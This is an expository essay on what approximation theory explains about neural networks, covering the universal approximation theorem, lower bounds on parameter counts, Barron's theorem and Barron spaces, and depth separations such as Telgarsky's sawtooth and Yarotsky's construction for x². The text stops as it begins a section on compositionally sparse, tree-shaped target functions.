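# Approximation theory as an explanation of what neural networks compute

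## What approximation theory asks about a neural network

Approximation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how closely simple functions can reproduce complicated ones, and how many simple pieces are needed. In one of its oldest results, Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can come as close as desired to any continuous function on an interval. A neural network is also a function built from simple pieces, and since the late 1980s mathematicians have used the same tools to work out which functions networks can reproduce and at what size. Whether such results explain anything about the networks engineers actually train is contested. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the approximation properties of shallow networks as relatively well understood, in a subject that otherwise still lacks a thorough mathematical account.

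### A function with adjustable weights

A network takes in a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one number or several. In between sit the neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, the activation function:

x ↦ σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)

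The most common choice in practice is ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons stand in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of the layer before. The number of neurons in a layer is the network's width, and the number of layers between input and output (the hidden layers) is its depth. The output is a plain weighted sum of the last hidden layer. A network with one hidden layer of m neurons therefore has the form

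F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x + b_m)

where each w_j is now a whole list of weights and the dot stands for the sum of products.

The weights and biases together are the parameters. A network with d inputs, one output, width W and depth L has (d+1)W + W(W+1)(L−1) + (W+1) of them. For example, ten inputs, width 100 and depth 3 give 21,401. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, use two maps to describe approximation by a network. The map M turns a list of n parameters into a function, and choosing the architecture fixes M. The map a turns the function to be approximated into a list of parameters. The formula for a network shows only M, but much of what follows depends on the map a.

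The target function, f, is the function to be reproduced. A common measure of the distance between f and a network F is the largest gap |f(x) − F(x)| over all permitted inputs x. The approximation error is the smallest distance that any setting of the weights achieves, and the approximation rate is the speed at which this error falls as neurons or parameters are added. Rates matter most here, but work on networks began with the cruder problem of whether the error goes to zero at all.

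### The universal approximation theorem

A network without a hidden layer cannot approximate every continuous function. For example, if the target output is 1 at two opposite corners of a square and 0 at the other two, a single neuron with an increasing activation function misses at least one of these values by 1/2 or more, whatever its weights. Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, remarks that failures of this kind led researchers to abandon the model with no hidden layer.

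One hidden layer removes the obstacle entirely. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that networks with one hidden layer can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded region, provided that σ is continuous and sigmoidal, meaning that it tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White reached nearly the same result in the same year by a different route, and in 1991 Hornik extended it to every continuous activation function that is bounded and not constant. None of these conditions fits ReLU, which grows without limit. The exact condition came in 1993 from Moshe Leshno, Vladimir Lin, Allan Pinkus and Shimon Schocken, and it is surprisingly short:

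Let σ be a continuous function of one variable. If σ is not a polynomial, then for every continuous f on a closed and bounded region K of d-dimensional space, and every ε > 0, there are a number m and weights a_j, w_j, b_j such that the network F(x) = Σ_{j=1}^m a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j) satisfies |f(x) − F(x)| < ε for all x in K. This is false if σ is a polynomial.

Pinkus later noted that a 1944 paper by Laurent Schwartz already contained the essential content. The "only if" half is easy to prove. If σ is a polynomial of degree k, every sum of such neurons is a polynomial of degree at most k, however many neurons it has.

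For ReLU and a single input, one can see the other half happen. Lay a grid of points t₀, t₁, …, t_N over the interval, a distance h apart, and combine three neurons:

tent_j(x) = [ReLU(x − t_{j−1}) − 2·ReLU(x − t_j) + ReLU(x − t_{j+1})] / h

To the left of t_{j−1} all three terms are zero. Then the first neuron switches on and the sum climbs in a straight line, reaching height 1 at t_j. There the second neuron switches on with twice the strength and opposite sign, and the sum descends at the same slope. At t_{j+1} the third neuron cancels what remains, and the sum stays at zero from there on. The result is a bump in the shape of a tent. Now multiply each tent by the value of the target at its peak and add:

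F(x) = f(t₀)·tent₀(x) + f(t₁)·tent₁(x) + … + f(t_N)·tent_N(x)

At a grid point only one tent is above zero, so F equals f there. Between grid points F is a straight line. For f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1, the largest error is 1/64 with four equal pieces and 1/256 with eight, by a formula in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016). *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) gives a short proof that a similar construction, with steps in place of tents, needs about C/ε neurons for error ε when the slope of the target never exceeds C.

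The numbers in this network's output layer come directly from the values f(t₀), f(t₁) and so on, so building it requires already knowing the target at every grid point. The network adds only the straight lines between those values, which makes it a lookup table with interpolation. In several dimensions the table becomes enormous. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a version with two hidden layers that divides the d-dimensional cube into cells of side δ and uses on the order of (1/δ)^d neurons, which is ten billion for ten inputs and cells of side 0.1.

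The general proof, for smooth activation functions, uses no tables, but it derives the universality of networks from that of polynomials. Pinkus's version starts with two neurons that have nearly equal weights, λ and λ + h, on a single input t. Subtract the first neuron's output from the second's and divide by h, and as h shrinks the result approaches the derivative with respect to the weight, which at λ = 0 equals t times a constant. Repeating the step gives t², t³ and every higher power, each times its own constant. If the activation function σ is smooth and not a polynomial, there is always a bias at which none of these constants is zero. Networks can therefore approximate every power of t, and hence every polynomial. By Weierstrass's theorem of 1885, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval, so networks can too. Averaging over shifted copies of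 σ extends the argument to activation functions with corners, such as ReLU, and sums of functions that each vary in a single direction extend it to many inputs.

The universality of neural networks is a doubtful explanation of why they work. Polynomials, splines (functions made of polynomial pieces) and wavelets are universal too, yet nobody has trained a polynomial to translate Chinese. DeVore and colleagues write that universality "certainly cannot be used to explain the success of NNs", since every standard method of numerical approximation has it. The theorem establishes only that good weights exist for some finite number of neurons m. The tutorial *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) lists the questions the theorem leaves open: how many neurons a given accuracy takes, whether training will find the weights, and whether a network fitted to finite data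 will do well on other data.

Still, the theorem matters because a useful class of functions ought to be universal. If networks with a hidden layer had failed this condition, the failure would have been decisive against them, as it was against the model with no hidden layer. But almost all of their competitors are universal too.

### What accuracy costs

Approximation theory compares methods by how many parameters they need to approximate every function in a given class with error at most ε. Traditionally, these are classes of smooth functions. Here smoothness r means that all derivatives up to order r exist and stay within a fixed bound, say 1. With r = 1 the function cannot be steep, and with r = 2 its slope also cannot change quickly.

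Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli found the decisive lower bound in 1989. Suppose that some method assigns n parameters to each target of smoothness r on the d-dimensional unit cube, and that the parameters depend continuously on the target, so that nearby targets get nearby parameters. Suppose also that some fixed recipe, of any kind whatever, turns the parameters back into a function within ε of the target. Then

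n ≥ c·ε^(−d/r)

for a constant c that does not depend on ε. The bound is not about networks in particular. It holds for every method of this form, and Yarotsky applies it to ReLU networks simply by letting the recipe be the network and the parameters its weights.

If we ignore the constant, an error of ε = 0.1 with d = 10 inputs requires 10^10 parameters for a target of smoothness r = 1, and 10^5 for one of smoothness r = 2. Halving the error multiplies the first number by 1,024 and the second by 32. Even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and at r = 1 the same accuracy would take 10^784 parameters. This exponential growth with the number of inputs is the curse of dimensionality. The bound avoids it only if smoothness rises along with the dimension, as when r = d and the bound is 1/ε.

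The proof shows where the exponent comes from. It divides the cube into ℓ^d cells of side 1/ℓ and places one smooth bump in each. If a bump's derivatives up to order r are bounded, it can only reach a height of about ℓ^(−r) within its cell. Scaling the bumps independently, up or down, gives a family of targets with ℓ^d free settings. Karol Borsuk proved that a continuous map from a sphere into a space with too few dimensions must send some pair of opposite points to the same place. In this family, the opposite of a function f is −f. So if the method has fewer than ℓ^d parameters, it must pick the same parameters for some f of full height and for −f, and therefore approximate both by the same function. Where f reaches its peak, f and −f differ by about 2ℓ^(−r), so the error for at least one of them is at least about ℓ^(−r). An error below ℓ^(−r) thus requires at least about ℓ^d parameters,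 which is ε^(−d/r) when ε = ℓ^(−r).

This argument assumes that the map a is continuous, which may not be true of real methods. Some such restriction is necessary because, as DeVore and colleagues point out, a single parameter suffices without one. One can choose finitely many functions so that every target lies within ε of one of them, run a curve through them all, and use the position on the curve as the parameter. The error is then as small as one likes, but the slightest change in the parameter gives a quite different function, so the method is useless for computation. Requiring continuity excludes such constructions, but it may exclude too much. Yarotsky (2017), in *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks*, notes that the assumption need not hold for networks, and his earlier paper cites a proof that the best weights in general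 depend discontinuously on the target function, even with one hidden layer. Pinkus had likewise warned that some of the iterative methods then in use were not necessarily continuous.

Yarotsky's 2016 paper contains a lower bound that does not assume continuity. It shows that a fixed ReLU architecture that must approximate every target in the class needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/(2r)) weights. In the example, this lowers the bound from 10^10 weights to 10^5, and from 10^5 to roughly 316. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats the gap between the exponents d/r and d/(2r) as a benefit of very deep networks. Yarotsky worked out the best rates for such networks in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018), with a proof that relies on storing and extracting individual bits of information. If depth grows only like a power of log(1/ε), the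 exponent returns to d/r, up to logarithmic factors. Giving up continuity saves many weights, but the exponent is still proportional to d, so the curse of dimensionality remains.

A more serious reservation is that the bound concerns the worst target in the class. Shen, Yang and Zhang point out in *Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width* (2020) that the 1989 theorem does not rule out approximating most functions of practical interest with small networks whose weights are chosen continuously. However, for networks with one hidden layer and any continuous activation function, a slightly weaker bound, on the order of ε^(−(d−1)/r) neurons, holds without assuming continuous selection. Pinkus reports a result of Vitaly Maiorov, Ron Meir and Joel Ratsaby showing that the targets that obey this weaker bound make up a large part of the class, in the sense of measure. A smooth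 function picked at random is therefore probably hard to approximate, and the functions that people care about are unusual if they are easy.

Over the class as a whole, networks do no better than older methods. Pinkus proves that one hidden layer with a smooth activation function reaches the rate ε^(−d/r) by having the network copy polynomials, which reach the same rate on their own. He then wonders whether the model is worth using at all, at least with a single hidden layer. Yarotsky's construction for deep ReLU networks also uses local polynomials and comes within a factor of log(1/ε) of that rate. Knowing only a target's smoothness therefore gives no reason to prefer a network or, when there are many inputs, to expect any method to succeed.

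Yet networks with thousands of inputs do succeed, so the targets they succeed on must have some property beyond ordinary smoothness. An explanation based on approximation has to identify that property. Two candidates have received most of the attention. The first is a limit on how much the target oscillates. Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that a suitable limit gives an approximation rate whose exponent does not depend on d. The second is that the target is built up from small parts, which is the subject of a large literature on depth. Either explanation also requires evidence that real targets have the property, which a theorem about networks alone cannot provide.

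### Approximation, generalization, optimization

A trained network can do badly on new inputs for any of three reasons. There may be no setting of its weights that comes close to the target. Good settings may exist, but the training examples do not single them out, and the network fits the examples but goes wrong elsewhere. Or the examples may have been enough, but the training procedure got stuck or stopped early. Learning theorists study these failures under the headings of approximation, generalization and optimization, respectively. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, starts from this division and treats approximation as the study of what a network can represent, before training is considered.

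Another theorem in Pinkus's survey shows how different the headings are. For any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, a network with one hidden layer of k neurons can take any k prescribed values at any k distinct inputs. A thousand neurons are therefore enough to match a thousand labelled images exactly, even if the labels were assigned at random. A perfect fit to the examples is no evidence that the network is close to the target on other inputs. The theorem also doesn't help to find the weights. For this reason, DeVore and colleagues advise skepticism about approximation rates for networks when there is no accompanying method for constructing the approximation. In their main analysis, they assume full access to the target, which a learner never has.

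Separating questions about approximation, training and generalization helps keep claims apart, but the questions may not be independent. A property that lets a small network approximate a target, such as being built from small parts, can also make it easier to generalize from few examples. Training also fails to find some targets that a deep network can express compactly. A proof about one question therefore does not by itself carry over to another, even if the truth about trained networks involves all three together.

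### Hoogland's argument

These doubts about the division come from *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* (2023), an essay that draws out the consequences for readers outside mathematics. Jesse Hoogland wrote it during a training programme in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend, for people who work in that field. These readers want to know what a trained network is doing internally, and they often encounter universal approximation as a ready explanation of why networks can do anything at all.

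Hoogland objects that the answer is too general. It does not distinguish networks from polynomials or lookup tables, and it does not address the resources required. Specifying a yes-or-no function of d binary inputs takes 2^d bits in general, because there are 2^(2^d) such functions. For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, this exceeds the number of bits in the observable universe. Any function that can be computed in practice must therefore have far more structure than an arbitrary one. Hoogland concludes that we cannot separate what is special about networks from what is special about real-world targets, and that the informative theorems assume something specific about the target. He proposes that real targets mostly vary slowly, and that they break into sub-tasks that can be solved step by step, as one adds a long column of numbers by adding two at a time.

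He puts more weight on the steps than on the slow variation, because shallow and deep networks both favour slowly varying functions, and the success of deep networks is what needs explaining. He cites research on the insides of trained networks, which has found what look like models of a situation and algorithms with several stages. He argues that a network with a single hidden layer has no room for these and works much like an interpolated lookup table. That is a fair description of the tent construction, but it is less clear that it fits every trained network with one hidden layer, since training need not produce tents.

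The title alludes to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which any two optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. On Hoogland's reading, the lunch is cheap rather than free, because a method can be efficient on some targets if it gives up others. When a reader asked how the theorem bears on approximation, another replied that no method can do much better than the rest on a large class of targets, but a guarantee may be possible for a smaller class. The reply is sensible, but the 1989 bound supports the same conclusion more firmly, because it concerns approximation error directly and does not average over problems that never come up.

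The negative half of the argument, that universality explains very little, seems sound to me. The positive half is weaker, as Hoogland acknowledges. Most theorems on the advantage of depth concern artificial target functions, and he grants that extending them to real ones requires convenient assumptions about the world. He also admits that real functions contain oscillations that matter. He relies on a pattern across many special results, most of which involve targets with sequential or modular structure. This is some evidence, but it comes from examples that mathematicians were able to analyse, not from measurements of real tasks. One commenter also objected that networks generalize less well than people suppose, citing work on the failures of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. If the commenter is right, there is less success to explain.

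### Four questions for each case

Approximation theorems differ widely in what they leave open, so it helps to ask the same questions about every proposed explanation. The universal approximation theorem shows how these questions work.

1. Which behaviour does the result explain? A network may manage with few parameters, settle on one function rather than another, improve at a certain pace with size, or carry out a particular computation, and these call for different explanations. The universal approximation theorem accounts only for the absence of a barrier: no continuous target is out of reach in principle.

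2. Is the claim about the best possible network or about the trained one? Here it is plainly about the best possible one. The weights exist, and training may or may not arrive anywhere near them.

3. Does the result give a number that a measurement could contradict? The authors behind *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) make falsifiable quantitative predictions a mark of the theory they expect to emerge. The universal approximation theorem makes none. If a network of a thousand neurons fails, the theorem still holds, because a larger one would have succeeded. A rate does better, since one can train networks of several sizes and compare the slope, although a lower bound on the worst target in a class leaves the slope for any particular target open.

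4. Do the trained weights match the construction in the proof? For the tents one would look for neurons in groups of three, with output weights in the proportion 1 to −2 to 1 and corners spaced evenly along the input. A network could approximate the same curve equally well with its corners bunched where the curve bends, and the theorem would be just as true of it. In that case the proof would have shown that the task is possible without showing how the network does it.

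## Barron's theorem and one hidden layer in high dimensions

The first property proposed to explain why networks can handle many inputs is a limit on how much the target function oscillates. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, measured oscillation with the Fourier transform, which breaks a function f into waves. Each wave has a frequency vector ω that sets its direction and how rapidly it varies. The number f̂(ω) gives the wave's strength and phase, so f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω.

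Barron's constant adds up the strengths of all the waves, counting each in proportion to its frequency:

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

A weak high-frequency component can contribute as much to C_f as a strong low-frequency one. C_f can be finite only if the first derivatives of f are bounded, but this is not sufficient. On a bounded region, continuous derivatives up to order about d/2 + 2 are sufficient, though many functions with far fewer derivatives also have a finite C_f.

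### The theorem and its proof

Let f be a target with finite C_f, σ any sigmoidal activation function, and μ any probability distribution on the ball of radius r around the origin. Then for every n there is a network f_n with one hidden layer of n neurons such that

∫ (f(x) − f_n(x))² μ(dx) ≤ (2rC_f)²/n

The number of inputs d does not appear in the exponent. Quadrupling the number of neurons halves the bound on the root-mean-square error, whether there are ten inputs or ten thousand. The network has only (d+2)n + 1 parameters. Bounding the average error over μ is weaker than bounding the largest error, but μ can be any distribution, including the one that produces the data.

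The proof begins by writing the target as an average. Since f is real, its waves combine into cosines, and f(x) − f(0) equals the integral of [cos(ω·x + θ) − cos θ]·|f̂(ω)| over all ω, where θ is the phase at ω. Now multiply and divide by |ω|. The weights |ω||f̂(ω)|/C_f add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over frequencies, and f(x) − f(0) is the average under this distribution of the functions

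g_ω(x) = (C_f/|ω|)·[cos(ω·x + θ) − cos θ]

A cosine changes by no more than its argument does, so none of these functions exceeds rC_f in size on the ball.

The next step is to replace the waves with neurons. Each g_ω varies only in the direction of ω, so a staircase of small steps along that direction can approximate it as closely as desired. The slope of g_ω is at most C_f and the ball is 2r across, so the heights of all the steps, both up and down, total at most 2rC_f. A steep sigmoid can approximate each step. Apart from the constant f(0), the target is therefore an average of infinitely many neurons, each with an output weight no larger than 2rC_f.

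Finally, we draw n of these neurons at random and take their mean. At every input x, the expected value of this mean is correct. A single draw has variance at most (2rC_f)², and averaging n draws divides the variance by n, so the expected squared error is at most (2rC_f)²/n. At least one set of n neurons must have an error no larger than the expected one, and the mean of that set is the network f_n. Barron credits this argument to Bernard Maurey. The margin of error in an opinion poll similarly depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country.

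### Fixed and adapted features

Barron's second theorem concerns methods that choose n functions h₁, …, h_n before seeing the target and then adjust only the coefficients of their weighted sum. Polynomials of a given degree work like this, as do splines on a fixed grid and networks whose hidden weights stay frozen. For any such choice, some target on the unit cube with C_f ≤ C has a root-mean-square error of at least

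κ·(C/d)·n^(−1/d)

where κ is a positive constant that depends on neither n nor d.

The argument uses the waves cos(2πk·x), where k runs over lists of d non-negative whole numbers. These waves are orthogonal to one another on the cube. Linear combinations of n fixed functions span at most n dimensions, so among the 2n waves of lowest frequency, they capture on average at most half of a wave's squared length, and at least one wave loses half or more. A wave of frequency ω can have amplitude C/|ω| within the limit on C_f. In high dimensions there are so many low-frequency waves that the 2n-th lowest frequency is only of order d·n^(1/d), so the poorly captured wave can have a large amplitude.

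With ten inputs, halving this lower bound takes 1,024 times as many fixed functions, while halving the upper bound for networks takes four times as many neurons. With two inputs, both exponents are 1/2 and the comparison shows no advantage for networks. A fixed set must cover every wave that a target might contain, whereas a network needs neurons only for the waves that are present. Universality could not show this difference between networks and polynomials. The comparison concerns the worst target in the class, so a fixed set that happens to suit a particular target can still approximate it very well.

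The advantage also disappears if training leaves the hidden weights where they started. Wojtowytsch and E point out in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2020) that very wide networks with large initial weights can fit their data with minimal changes to the parameters. Such a network behaves like a weighted sum of fixed random features, to which Barron's lower bound applies. Under mean-field scaling, which divides the output by the number of neurons, the hidden weights can change substantially during training. Barron's theorem can therefore explain a trained network's success only if the hidden weights have adapted to the target.

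Building on a lemma of Lee Jones, Barron showed that adding neurons one at a time, without changing the earlier hidden weights, preserves the 1/n rate. This is only a partial method for finding good weights, because each step requires a search for a nearly optimal neuron, and he knew of no algorithm that provably does this in time polynomial in d. The number of examples is less of an obstacle. A companion result bounds the mean squared error by a multiple of C_f·√((d/N) log N) for N examples and a suitable number of neurons, provided that one can find the best-fitting network.

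### The size of the constant

The Gaussian f(x) = exp(−|x|²/2) is a favourable example. Its Fourier transform is f̂(ω) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−|ω|²/2), which is the density of d independent standard normal variables. C_f is therefore the average length of a vector of these variables. The average squared length is d, and an average length never exceeds the square root of the average squared length, so C_f ≤ √d. For d = 100 and r = 1, the bound on the mean squared error is 400/n, so 40,000 neurons guarantee an error of at most 0.01. This guarantee is conservative, since the function only varies between 1 and about 0.61 on the unit ball, and a constant achieves a mean squared error below 0.04.

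For a bad case, group an even number of inputs into pairs and multiply together one factor for each pair (s, t):

h(s, t) = ½·(1 + cos πs + cos πt − cos πs · cos πt)

The product stays between −1 and 1. When the inputs are zeros and ones, it equals −1 if an odd number of pairs are (1, 1), and 1 otherwise. The strengths of the waves in each factor sum to 2, and because the factors involve different inputs, these sums multiply to give 2^(d/2) for the whole product. All but one of the product's waves have a frequency of at least π, so C_f is greater than 2^(d/2). For d = 100, C_f is about 2.5 × 10^16, and the theorem guarantees a mean squared error of 0.01 on the unit ball only with more than 10^35 neurons.

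One can therefore object that the curse of dimensionality has moved from the exponent into the constant. Barron raised this objection himself, observing that C_f, as an integral over d dimensions, is often exponentially large, and typically so for functions that depend only on |x|, except the Gaussian. His first reply was that fixed features do even worse in such cases. If C grows exponentially, their lower bound C/(d·n^(1/d)) is small only if n grows faster than exponentially.

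Barron also replied with a long list of target functions that have moderate constants. If a function varies in only one direction, its C_f does not depend on d. For a decision tree with m nodes on d yes-or-no inputs, the corresponding constant is at most πmd. Sums, products and certain compositions of functions in the class stay in the class, and Barron suggested that functions in science and engineering often arise this way. But a product of many functions can have a very large constant. In the bad example, each factor has a moderate constant, but the product's constant grows exponentially with d because there are d/2 factors.

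A large constant does not prove that a target is hard, either. The majority function is 1 when at least half of d yes-or-no inputs are 1. A single step neuron computes it, yet Barron cites a proof that no polynomial in d bounds the sum of the absolute values of its Fourier coefficients on the corners of the cube. If a smooth sigmoid of x₁ + … + x_d supplies the values between the corners, C_f is only of order √d. The theorem allows any continuation outside the set where accuracy matters, so the relevant constant is the smallest that any continuation gives. Barron left open how to find it.

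In *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, Schavemaker (2025) makes a different objection. At the classical rate of n^(−r/d), an error of n^(−1/2) corresponds to smoothness r = d/2, far more than functions with finite C_f must have in the ordinary sense. Schavemaker shows, however, that these functions belong to a space defined by another kind of smoothness, better suited to networks with one hidden layer, and concludes that in this sense they do not defy the curse. Barron's bound still holds, but on this argument networks need the functions to be highly regular in a way that counting derivatives does not measure.

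### Spaces built from neurons

Barron's constant measures waves, although the network consists of neurons. Later definitions drop the detour. Weinan E, Chao Ma and Lei Wu start from a network of infinite width,

f(x) = ∫ a·σ(w·x + b) π(da, dw, db)

where π is a probability distribution over the weights of a neuron. For ReLU, the Barron norm of f is the smallest possible value of

∫ |a|·(|w|₁ + |b|) π(da, dw, db)

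where |w|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the input weights. One has to take the smallest value because many distributions π produce the same function. Maurey's sampling argument then applies directly, with no waves or staircases. As Wojtowytsch and E note, a space that Francis Bach had introduced under the name F₁ is a special case.

Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, use a still more general definition. They begin with a dictionary, which for ReLU contains the neurons whose input weights have length 1 and whose biases lie in a fixed range. The variation norm of f is the smallest c such that weighted sums of dictionary entries, with absolute weights adding up to at most c, come arbitrarily close to f. For ReLU this gives the same space as the definition of E, Ma and Wu. A finite integral of (1 + |ω|)²|f̂(ω)| guarantees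 a finite variation norm for ReLU, but the converse fails. Barron's condition, which has |ω| to the first power, does not guarantee a finite variation norm for ReLU.

Within these spaces the best possible rates are now known. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and bounded output weights, the root-mean-square error over functions of variation norm at most 1 falls like

n^(−1/2 − 3/(2d))

and Siegel and Xu prove that no larger exponent is possible. The best set of n fixed features achieves n^(−3/(2d)). Choosing the features to suit the target is therefore worth exactly a factor of n^(−1/2). With 100 inputs, halving the error takes slightly less than four times as many adapted neurons, or about 10^20 times as many fixed features. Their lower bounds also cover every method that selects n parameters continuously, and none of these has a better exponent than the network. All of this concerns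 one hidden layer. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks*, also from 2021, lists a comparable theory for deeper networks as a major open problem.

The norm of E, Ma and Wu relies on the fact that multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) lack this property, and a norm copied from the ReLU case can degenerate. In *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, Lu and Zhang (2026) therefore extend the definitions by letting the penalty on large weights depend on the activation function. If the activation function is smooth and the penalty grows fast enough, every function in the resulting space has bounded derivatives up to a chosen order.

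Work on differential equations matters more for explanation, because it can show that a target belongs to the class instead of assuming it. *Regularity of Second-Order Elliptic PDEs in Spectral Barron Spaces* (2026) treats elliptic equations, which describe steady states such as the final temperature of a heated body. If the functions that define the equation lie in a suitable Fourier-based Barron space, so does the solution, and a network with on the order of ε^(−2) neurons approximates it within ε. *Variable-Coefficient Parabolic Equations and Finite-Horizon Hamilton--Jacobi--Bellman Equations in Augmented Spectral Barron Spaces* (2026) takes the same approach to equations that evolve in time and to equations from optimal control. At least in the elliptic case, applying the result still requires checking that the functions defining the equation meet this condition.

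### Measurements

Wojtowytsch and E tested the idea on two artificial targets. The first, the difference between the distances from x to two fixed points, has a Barron norm that grows like √d. The second, a difference between two maxima taken over the coordinates, has a bounded slope but no finite Barron norm. In several dimensions, they trained networks of 1,500 ReLU neurons by gradient descent on 20,000 random points. The error fell at almost the same pace in every dimension for the first target, but noticeably more slowly as the dimension rose for the second. The networks' Barron norm rose slowly during training on the second target, and they expected it to keep rising, but they expected it to level off on the first.

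The experiment is evidence that the Barron norm matters for training as well as for the best possible network, at least on two targets chosen for contrast. None of the works discussed here measures C_f or a Barron norm for photographs, speech or text, so they leave open whether the targets of practical interest have small norms. Computing C_f directly would mean estimating a Fourier integral over hundreds of dimensions from scattered examples. An upper estimate from trained networks looks more feasible. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, written as a plain sum over neurons, the total of |a_j|·(|w_j|₁ + |b_j|) is at least the Barron norm of the function it computes. If this total levelled off while the error on new data kept falling, that would suggest that the real target lies in the space. A total that kept climbing would be harder to interpret, since training may have found weights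 with a larger total than the function requires.

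## Depth and functions built from small parts

Limited oscillation is one property that could make targets easy to approximate. Researchers have proposed another, which is being built from small parts that each use the results of earlier ones. The layers of a deep network also use the results of earlier layers, so depth ought to suit such targets. In 2015 Matus Telgarsky studied an example where one can count exactly how much depth helps.

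### Folding an interval

Two ReLU neurons make a tent on the interval from 0 to 1:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

The tent function T(x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) covers the interval from 0 to 1, and as x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) covers it again in reverse. The graph of T(T(x)) is therefore two tents side by side, each half as wide. Each further composition doubles the number of tents, so composing ten copies of T gives a sawtooth with 512 teeth and 1,024 straight pieces. The network that computes it has ten layers of two neurons, for a total of 20 neurons and 61 parameters.

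A ReLU neuron with a single input has one corner, so a network with one hidden layer can have at most as many corners as it has neurons. The sawtooth has 1,023 corners between 0 and 1. Such a network therefore needs at least 1,024 neurons to reproduce it, one for each corner and one to set the initial slope.

A shallow network with fewer than 1,023 neurons has a largest error of at least 1/2 on the sawtooth, which is no better than the constant function 1/2. The sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1 at the points 0, 1/1024, 2/1024 and so on up to 1. If a network's error stays below 1/2 everywhere, its output must be below 1/2 at the first of these points, above 1/2 at the second, and so on, so it crosses 1/2 at least 1,024 times. Each straight piece of the output can cross 1/2 only once, so the network needs at least 1,024 pieces and hence at least 1,023 neurons.

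But few people want to compute a sawtooth. Its slope is 1,024 or −1,024 almost everywhere, so a shift of less than 0.001 in the input can move the output from 0 to 1. In a 2016 paper, Yarotsky made the example much more useful by building an ordinary function, x², out of sawtooths.

Take a grid on the interval with spacing h, and join the values of x² at neighbouring grid points by straight lines. Each line lies above the parabola, by h²/4 at the midpoint. If we now add the midpoints to the grid, the new approximation is lower than the old one by h²/4 at each midpoint, equal to it at the old grid points, and the difference is straight in between. This difference is a row of equal teeth. Write T_s for the tent composed s times, and start from the single line f(x) = x. Halving the spacing m times gives

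x² ≈ x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − … − T_m(x)/4^m

with a largest error of 2^(−2m−2). A deep network produces T₁, T₂ and the rest in successive layers anyway, and a third neuron in each layer can carry the running total forward. With m = 10, 30 neurons achieve an error of 2^(−22), or about 2.4 × 10^(−7).

If a network with one hidden layer has p straight pieces on the interval, at least one piece has length 1/p or more. On that piece, any straight line misses the parabola by at least 1/(8p²) somewhere. Matching the deep network's accuracy therefore takes at least 725 pieces, which require at least 724 neurons. To reach an error of ε, the number of neurons grows like log(1/ε) in the deep network and like ε^(−1/2) in the shallow one.

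A network that can approximate squares can also approximate products, because xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²], and from products it can build polynomials. Yarotsky's deep ReLU networks approximate local polynomials this way. Depth reduces the number of units each polynomial needs, but the construction still needs a polynomial for every cell of the cube, so the curse of dimensionality is as bad as before for the class of all smooth functions.

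The advantage for x² is also peculiar to ReLU. With a smooth activation function σ and a bias b where its second derivative is not zero, two neurons in a single layer suffice for any accuracy:

[σ(b + hx) + σ(b − hx) − 2σ(b)] / (h²·σ″(b))

approaches x² as h shrinks. What looks like a benefit of depth can thus be a way of making up for an activation function that has no curvature.

Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found a separation in 2016 that does not rely on this weakness. Their target function takes d inputs, depends almost only on the distance |x| of the input x from the origin, and oscillates as that distance grows. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it with a number of neurons polynomial in d. The first layer squares each coordinate, and the second approximates a function of the sum of those squares, |x|². Eldan and Shamir proved that a network with one hidden layer needs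 a number of neurons exponential in d to bring the average squared error, measured under a probability distribution they constructed, below a certain constant. The result holds for essentially all activation functions in use.

A small shallow network cannot approximate a radial target like this one well because each hidden neuron varies in only one direction, so all the waves in its Fourier transform lie along one line. A radial target's waves are spread equally over all directions, and in high dimensions the lines from a small network's neurons pass close to very few of them. Barron's constant can hardly be moderate for such a target, since his theorem would then guarantee an accurate small shallow network, which Eldan and Shamir rule out.

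### Targets shaped like trees

The sawtooth and the radial function are single examples. Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Tomaso Poggio and their co-authors looked for a whole class of targets on which depth pays, and settled on functions built from few simple functions that each take few inputs. They now call this property compositional sparsity. With eight inputs, an example is

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)) )

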